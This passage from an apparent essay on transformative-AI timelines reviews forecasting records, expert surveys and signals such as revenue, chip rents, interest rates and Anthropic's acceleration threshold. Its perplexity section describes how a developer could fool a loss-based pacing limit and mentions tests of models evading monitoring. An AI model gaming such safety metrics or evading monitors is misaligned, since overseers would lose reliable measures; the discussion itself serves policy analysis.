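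However, the American government can already get much of what it wants by contract. In May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Several developers also let government testers examine new models before release. If the government took ownership of the companies, it would have to fund the data centres and keep researchers who could resign. The courts might also block the takeover, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

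Trump has shown no wish to run the companies' research, and said in September that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. But his term ends in January 2029, and his successors will be in office for most of the years up to 2036. They may face much more powerful systems and feel less able to leave them alone. Closer control through contracts, security rules and vetoes over release still looks more likely than public ownership. A few firms would then produce transformative AI, but they might need a government's consent to use it.

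## How forecasts have fared and what forecasters now expect

Almost everyone who forecast AI progress in 2025 underestimated it. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events), AI experts, the general public, the heads of AI companies and himself with what happened over about 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

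Many of these forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since mid-2025. It includes 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined in August 2025, so his forecasts are also on record.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd, higher than most: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
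| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd, well above average: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

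Todd has a stake in this result because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also reports his own errors, and in most of them he predicted slower progress than occurred. But his median forecast of $225 billion for frontier revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $131 billion this autumn.

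Other forecasters did better on some of the same tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7 percent. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two others. Its only large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where it was 20 points too low. Progress in 2025 was therefore reasonably predictable, though accuracy varied a lot among forecasters.

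Superforecasters have underestimated AI before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk, and 38 of its questions have since resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher on three well-known tests than participants had expected, and that superforecasters were further off than others. Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to catch up by 2028 on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people at predicting events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that several systems had probably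 caught up by July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the questions resolved by February mostly concerned the near future and topics with plenty of data, which suit AI.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. LEAP's median expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

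These results are weaker evidence about transformative AI than they look. Many of the misses come from the same mistake. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd says his own forecasts often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Most of the questions are also about tests or company revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Someone who expects a transformed economy in 2035 and someone who expects one in 2075 would both have predicted an ordinary 2026, so 18 months of data are not enough to judge which is the better forecaster.

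### Three changes of mood

Expected dates moved earlier after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. In January 2025 Dario Amodei thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" was likely within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away. Todd's rule for company leaders would put Amodei's date between 2027 and 2034 and Hassabis's between 2028 and 2040, but nobody has tested whether the rule holds over such long periods.

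By the end of 2025 opinion had swung back toward later dates. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the expected date for a demanding version of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in about a year. 80,000 Hours (2026) gives several reasons. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at messier work, but the new models still couldn't reliably book a flight. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement seemed to come from letting them think for longer. They could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to let them think for a hundred minutes about everyday questions. Reinforcement learning also looked very inefficient, because a model could reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right. Toby Ord estimated that it might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining.

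Then Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and in December tens of thousands of programmers found that it could finish substantial projects on its own. Wiblin had just prepared an explanation of why everyone had become pessimistic, which he has since called possibly the worst-timed thing he ever published. By July his evidence for earlier dates included company revenue, METR's time horizons and a mathematical discovery. It also included signs that longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed, which weakened one of the main reasons for the pessimism of 2025. In November the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

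Forecasters' mood changed much more than the underlying trend in capabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at roughly the same fast rate through most of this period, including the months when forecasters were moving their dates back. Short trends in revenue can mislead just as badly. In the months before May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing at a rate of 85 times a year, and Wiblin noted that at that rate it would equal the whole world's output by early 2028. Its run rate then rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of three to four times a year, which is still extraordinary growth but far too slow to match world output by early 2028.

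### Current forecasts

LEAP asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

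Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people at all tasks and in all occupations. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a much earlier poll about "high-level machine intelligence". The newest source on the economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public.

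| Who | Asked | Event | Median | Spread or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 25 percent by 2039, 75 percent by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 80 percent chance that it arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | Around January 2026 | "Strong" AGI | November 2033 | July 2031 a year earlier |
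| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028 across six methods |
| Five groups (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*) | Published March 2026 | Yearly growth of the US economy | 2.5 percent | Same median in every group |
| *History:* AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | AI better than people at all tasks | 2047 | 10 percent by 2027 |
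| *History:* AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | AI better than people in all occupations | 2116 | 10 percent by 2037 |
| *History:* AI experts (Müller and Bostrom) | By 2014 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 | 90 percent by 2075 |

LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which experts give an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, their 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 falls to about 20 percent (0.8 × 0.25), and the chance by the end of 2036 must be lower still. The date at which AGI becomes more likely than not moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

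The same panel sounds much less cautious on another question. LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 24 percent chance to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, or 35 percent in total for a change roughly as large as the definition of transformative AI requires. Superforecasters gave a total of 31.5 percent. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

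Experts seem to think transformation by 2040 is more likely than AGI by 2039. This is partly because AI could transform the world without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI. It is also partly because the 35 percent is an average, which a few very confident experts can raise a great deal, while the AGI dates are medians. For example, if five experts give chances of 5, 5, 10, 70 and 85 percent, the average is 35 but the median is only 10.

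The median forecast of 2.5 percent economic growth is about a tenth of the rate that Cotra's definition requires, though her rate is for the whole world. AI company employees gave the same median as everyone else, even though all five groups expect substantial advances in AI by 2030. If AI progresses as fast as in the survey's fastest scenario, growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, according to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026).

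Few surveys ask whether a handful of firms will build transformative AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 experts who will be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Of these, 46 percent said a few actors, 54 percent said dozens of states and other organisations, and hardly anyone chose an answer in between. CFR thinks those who said a few actors expect progress to keep requiring enormous amounts of compute, while those who said dozens expect breakthroughs that make frontier models cheap.

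### What a change of wording can do

The 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" is hard to explain by evidence. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also be able to do every job. Respondents probably pictured something different for each question. Perhaps "all occupations" made them think of nurses and judges, and "all tasks" of things a computer does. According to Sarma and colleagues, reframing a question can move answers by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The median forecast for all tasks also moved 13 years earlier between two editions of the survey held a year apart.

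Wording can affect probability estimates even more than it affects forecast dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

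LEAP's early results had a different problem. Its members read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each as closest to reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that some readers took those shares as probabilities. Suppose every member is certain that progress will fall exactly between slow and moderate, and expects the panel to split evenly. They would all answer 50 percent for "slow" despite having no doubt about what will happen. The post also criticizes even the slow scenario for assuming progress, such as household robots, that forecasters elsewhere treat as uncertain.

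### Who answers

People who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to work at an AI company or use the forecasting site Metaculus. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Views on timing differed between researchers at frontier companies and those elsewhere. Staff at frontier companies often own shares that would gain from rapid progress, but they also see models months before anyone else does, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of their view comes from bias and how much from better information.

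Other groups have interests too. The AI Futures Project's case for a pause is stronger if danger is close. An academic whose field AI might replace has reasons to doubt that it will. Surveys of published researchers avoid some of this bias, but someone who designs neural networks may not be skilled at predicting when hospitals will reorganise around AI.

### How much weight forecasts deserve

Sarma and colleagues warn that very few forecasts about AGI have resolved, so nobody knows which methods work over ten years or more. They advise governments to treat the forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They also found that people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data still disagree widely about dates.

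Measurements of what AI does now deserve more weight than any survey in the table as evidence of when the capability will arrive. LEAP's experts answered before the autumn's wave of mathematical results and before METR's report on Anthropic. Their median is also at the late end of the range that Müller and Bostrom reported more than ten years ago, which suggests that many experts change their minds slowly. Still, the LEAP survey and Erdil's median of 2040 are good reasons not to be certain about 2027. Most of the survey's respondents have read the same arguments as the AI Futures Project and were not persuaded.

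Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would progress on tests and research, but they have been about right on economic growth and jobs, so moving every date earlier would be a mistake. Their growth forecasts deserve more trust than their dates for AGI, at least for the next few years. By the early 2030s that record may be of little use, because it comes entirely from a period when AI could not yet do most jobs.

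## Signals that would tell the views apart

Forecasts made in 2026 can't settle a question about 2036, but measurements over the next two to five years could show which view is closest to the truth. A useful signal passes four tests:

1. The views predict different readings.
2. It moves early enough for people to act on it.
3. Companies can't easily improve the reading without improving what it stands for.
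4. People outside the companies can check it.

No signal passes all four tests. World economic growth of 20 percent a year would settle the argument about transformation, but it would come too late for anyone to prepare. The share of code that AI writes changes early, but it is a poor way to tell the views apart because it is now high even at Google, which has not shown that its research is speeding up.

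The candidates fall into five groups:

- **Inputs**, such as computing power, are fairly visible and hard to fake. But all three views are compatible with rapid growth until about 2028.
- **Capabilities** move early, but developers can train for well-known tests. High scores also do nothing to refute people who expect institutions to change slowly.
- **Research speed** is the earliest sign of an intelligence explosion, but companies hold nearly all the data.
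- **Spread among developers**, measured by how far open-weight models lag, bears directly on whether a few firms will keep the technology. Outsiders can measure it only for released models.
- **Economic effects** are the hardest to fake and usually the last to appear. Revenue, chip rents and interest rates can move before productivity does.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for research speed. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI that automates research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

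In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself and not METR, thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

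How much progress appears to have sped up depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If the company's index now rises by 19 points a year, that is 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points a year but only about 1.6 times an earlier best of 12.

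A single measurement showing that progress has nearly doubled in speed can't distinguish a feedback loop from a one-time jump. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. AI agents did not cause that increase. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, predicted that the time horizon would grow more slowly again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. That slowdown had not appeared by November, when the time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year.

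The next few readings will therefore be more informative than the first crossing. The pace should rise to three or four times the old rate if AI is improving itself, but level off or fall back if Anthropic has only found a better training method. Mowshowitz quotes a more specific prediction from Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic could publish the figures needed to check this prediction, but its own models produce the ratings, so an outside assessor would have to check the ratings too.

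### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives the next word, "really", a probability of 1/2, then gives "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Researchers call this average the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and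 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it right after pretraining, before release, and because it has kept improving while many benchmarks have become too easy.

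OpenAI's figures also show the main weakness of perplexity as a signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's models showed almost no change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so anyone watching only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and has fallen a long way since. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

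Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that three OpenAI models had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but very different scores on Anthropic's capability index: 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, so a limit on loss would have stopped that model and allowed the more capable o3.

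Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit, perhaps by training smaller base models and then using much more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Citing Anthropic's post, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this worry in the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They warn that unused methods would pile up, and that someone could steal them or use them all at once when the limit ended.

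A company could also cheat by raising a capable model's perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could make subtler changes to its training text or to how it splits text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because they think even an incomplete limit would slow progress.

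In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3. With perplexity held fixed, progress would therefore have continued at about 52 percent of its normal speed (95 percent interval 35 to 75). Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to closed models, whose developers might put far more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit left them no other way to make progress.

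A steep fall in perplexity suggests that stronger models are coming, but a plateau doesn't mean that progress has stopped. Kaplan would combine three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. He would also have auditors inside the companies check the numbers.

### Coding gains and revenue

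The AI Futures Project bases its favourite forecasting method on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland and colleagues prefer this measure to the time horizon because they have a clearer idea of how large a speed-up full automation requires, roughly 20-fold.

In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times normal speed in seven months. The gain over normal speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to three and a half months because one unusually strong model had inflated the last survey, and Kokotajlo used five months. Staff probably exaggerate the gain, but the doubling time is still right if they always exaggerate by the same factor.

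The starting level of the speed-up matters less than one might expect. Kokotajlo's forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder assumes a twofold speed-up in August 2026. If the true speed-up was 1.2 times, the same method gives May 2029. If the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five, his forecast moves to early 2030.

His assumptions also imply a tenfold speed-up by the end of 2027. A controlled trial that found only a threefold gain by then would count heavily against the earliest forecasts. Trials are better evidence than surveys, though they have become hard to run because many programmers refuse to work without AI.

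Revenue comes closest to passing all four tests. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since customers are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. By his figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd wrote that if Anthropic kept up its pace after overtaking OpenAI, AI as a whole would be accelerating, but if it slowed to OpenAI's rate, the old trend would only continue.

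Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed to three- or fourfold a year, and OpenAI's revenue hardly grew in the autumn. By Todd's own test, revenue is not accelerating. That fits poorly with METR's report, but the companies may be holding back the models that would earn the most, and a shortage of chips limits how much they can sell. Competition from open-weight models also keeps prices below what AI is worth to its users. Weak revenue could therefore mean that AI is less useful than it looks, or that it is useful but many firms can supply it.

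Chip rents help to separate those explanations. When Todd wrote, an H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run roughly ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability, so each worker cost about 20 cents an hour. If AI could really replace office workers who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid far more for chips. The price of a given amount of computing normally falls by about 30 percent a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30 percent in four months. If the rent for an H100 rose to $10 or $20 an hour, that would be strong evidence that AI was doing valuable work, whoever had built the model. Delays in building data centres can also push rents up, though probably not that far for long.

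### Interest rates

*AGI and the EMH*, published in January 2023 by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argues that investors who expect transformative AI should already be saving less, which would raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

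A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 20 percent a year raises the real rate by 18 percentage points. A yearly risk of extinction raises the rate in much the same way as impatience does.

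Rates were far below such levels in 2023, so Chow and his coauthors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. At the end of 2025, inflation-protected American government bonds still paid only about 2 percent a year above inflation over ten years and about 2.5 percent over 30. Both rates had risen from below zero in 2021, but central banks' rate increases to fight inflation are a more obvious cause than AI.

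This evidence does little to rule out a modest chance of transformation. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for ten years, then either remains there or jumps to 20 percent for the next 20 years. With γ at 1, the real rate on a 30-year bond rises by about 11 points if investors are certain of the jump, by 2.2 points if they give it even odds, and by only a third of a point if they give it a 10 percent chance. The bond's payout is worth more to people if they are poorer, so the possibility that growth stays at 2 percent has the most influence on its price. A rise of a third of a point is too small to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves interest rates.

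Critics also doubt that the argument works when the gains go to a few owners. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes interest rates down. The same technology could therefore raise rates less if a few firms kept the profits than if most people expected a share. Others think investors haven't understood what is coming. Chow and his coauthors reply that anyone who understands it could bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors catch on, without waiting for the AI to arrive. That works only if the other investors catch on before the bet becomes too expensive to maintain.

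In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American interest rates, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell on average after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. In the simplest version of the theory, this means investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Low rates are only weak evidence that transformative AI is not coming, but a large rise in real rates would still be worth taking seriously if government borrowing and central bank policy could not explain it.

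### Expected readings

The three camps have not published comparable predictions for most of these signals. An asterisk in the table marks a figure inferred from a view's general argument or from current trends, rather than proposed by its holders. The revenue figures, for example, start from about $131 billion a year in autumn 2026. If revenue tripled every year, it would exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2028. At 50 percent annual growth, it would not reach $1 trillion until about the end of 2031.

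| Signal | Soon, by a few firms | Slowly, over decades | Soon, but widely spread | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the world's AI compute | 2028: doubling yearly*. 2031: slower, unless AI has raised economic growth | 2028: 50% a year*. 2031: 30%* | As for a few firms, but the top five developers use under half* | Companies buy chips they can't yet install |
| Success on new freelance projects | 2028: 90%*. 2031: nearly all* | If methods are the limit, 2028: under 70%*, 2031: under 85%*. If institutions are, any score | As for a few firms, with open-weight models close behind* | Developers trained on similar projects |
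| Pace of AI progress against the pace before AI helped | 2028: 5 times* at one or two firms. 2031: 10 times*, or already past a peak | 2028: up to 2 times*. 2031: up to 3* | 2028: 3 times* at many firms. 2031: 5 times* | A new training method, or a slow baseline |
| Programmers' speed-up in trials | 2028: 20 times. 2031: companies need no programmers* | 2028: 3 times*. 2031: 5 times* | 2028: 10 times*, even with open-weight models. 2031: 20 times* | Unusually easy tasks |
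| Pretraining loss on a shared text | 2028 and 2031: leader falls faster than followers* | 2028: slow fall*. 2031: nearly flat* | 2028 and 2031: followers match the leader within months* | A change in the training text |
| Open-weight lag on private tests | 2028: over 12 months*. 2031: over 24* | 2028 and 2031: 6 to 12 months* | 2028: under 6 months*. 2031: under 4* | Leaders hold back their best models |
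| Frontier developers' yearly revenue | 2028: $1 trillion*. 2031: over $5 trillion* | 2028: $300 billion*. 2031: $1 trillion* | 2028: $500 billion*. 2031: $2 trillion*, among dozens of firms | A price war or a chip shortage |
| Hourly rent of an H100 | 2028: $10*. 2031: $20* | 2028: under $2*. 2031: under $1* | As for a few firms* | Late data centres |
| Real rate on 30-year US bonds | 2028: 4 to 5%*. 2031: over 8%* | 2028 and 2031: 2 to 3%* | The same or higher* | Heavy government borrowing |
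| US total factor productivity growth | 2028: 1.5%*. 2031: over 3%* | 2028: 1%*. 2031: 1 to 1.5%* | 2028: 1.5%*. 2031: over 3%* | Recovery from a recession |

A deliberate slowdown could make the views that predict early transformative AI look wrong when they were only premature. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect an assessment for 2028, but a year-long pause would.

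The slow view is the hardest to refute by 2028, because its holders expect AI to become very capable long before the economy changes much. Only the economic readings for 2031 would really test it. The earliest forecasts can be tested much sooner. If 2028 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed development, that will count against the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027. It won't refute the group's view, because its members give wide date ranges that include a real chance of much later dates.

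### Reading several signals together

High test scores alongside flat productivity would fit the slow view, but also early adoption, when companies are still reorganising. Chip rents and revenue could tell these cases apart. If both were rising quickly, customers would be finding uses for AI and productivity would probably follow. If both were flat, AI would be less capable than its test scores suggest. But revenue could also stay flat while people used AI much more, if many developers offered equally good models and prices fell as a result.

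If one firm progressed rapidly while the lag between its models and open-weight ones shrank, that would suggest that methods were leaking or that distillation was working well. Even if the firm built the first transformative system, it might not be the only one with such a system for long. But the lag measured from public releases would also shrink if the firm stopped releasing its best models. Checking for this requires knowing when its staff began using each model, a date METR obtained from Anthropic. If the lag shrank when measured from public release dates but grew when measured from these internal dates, power would be concentrating even while open models seemed to be catching up.

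If AI research sped up but AI systems did no better on freelance projects or office tasks, that would suggest the acceleration was narrow. It would support the early forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher but not those of Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

Combining the evidence takes simple arithmetic, although people will disagree about the inputs. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in all three views and sees frontier revenue pass $1 trillion in 2028. She thinks this had a 60 percent chance if a few firms succeed soon, 10 percent if change is slow and 40 percent if AI spreads widely. Her confidence in the three views becomes 55, 9 and 36 percent, so she is now more confident that powerful AI is coming soon. Then the lag on private tests falls below six months, which she thinks had a 20, 30 and 60 percent chance under the same three views. Her confidence moves to 31, 8 and 61 percent,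 and she now thinks AI is more likely to spread widely than to stay with a few firms.

She multiplied the probabilities as if the two signals were independent, which they seldom are. A single strong model can raise test scores, revenue and chip rental prices in the same month, so three positive signals may reflect only one event. Signals from different sources, such as a trial of programmers, a government's private test of open-weight models and the price of bonds, provide stronger evidence when combined.
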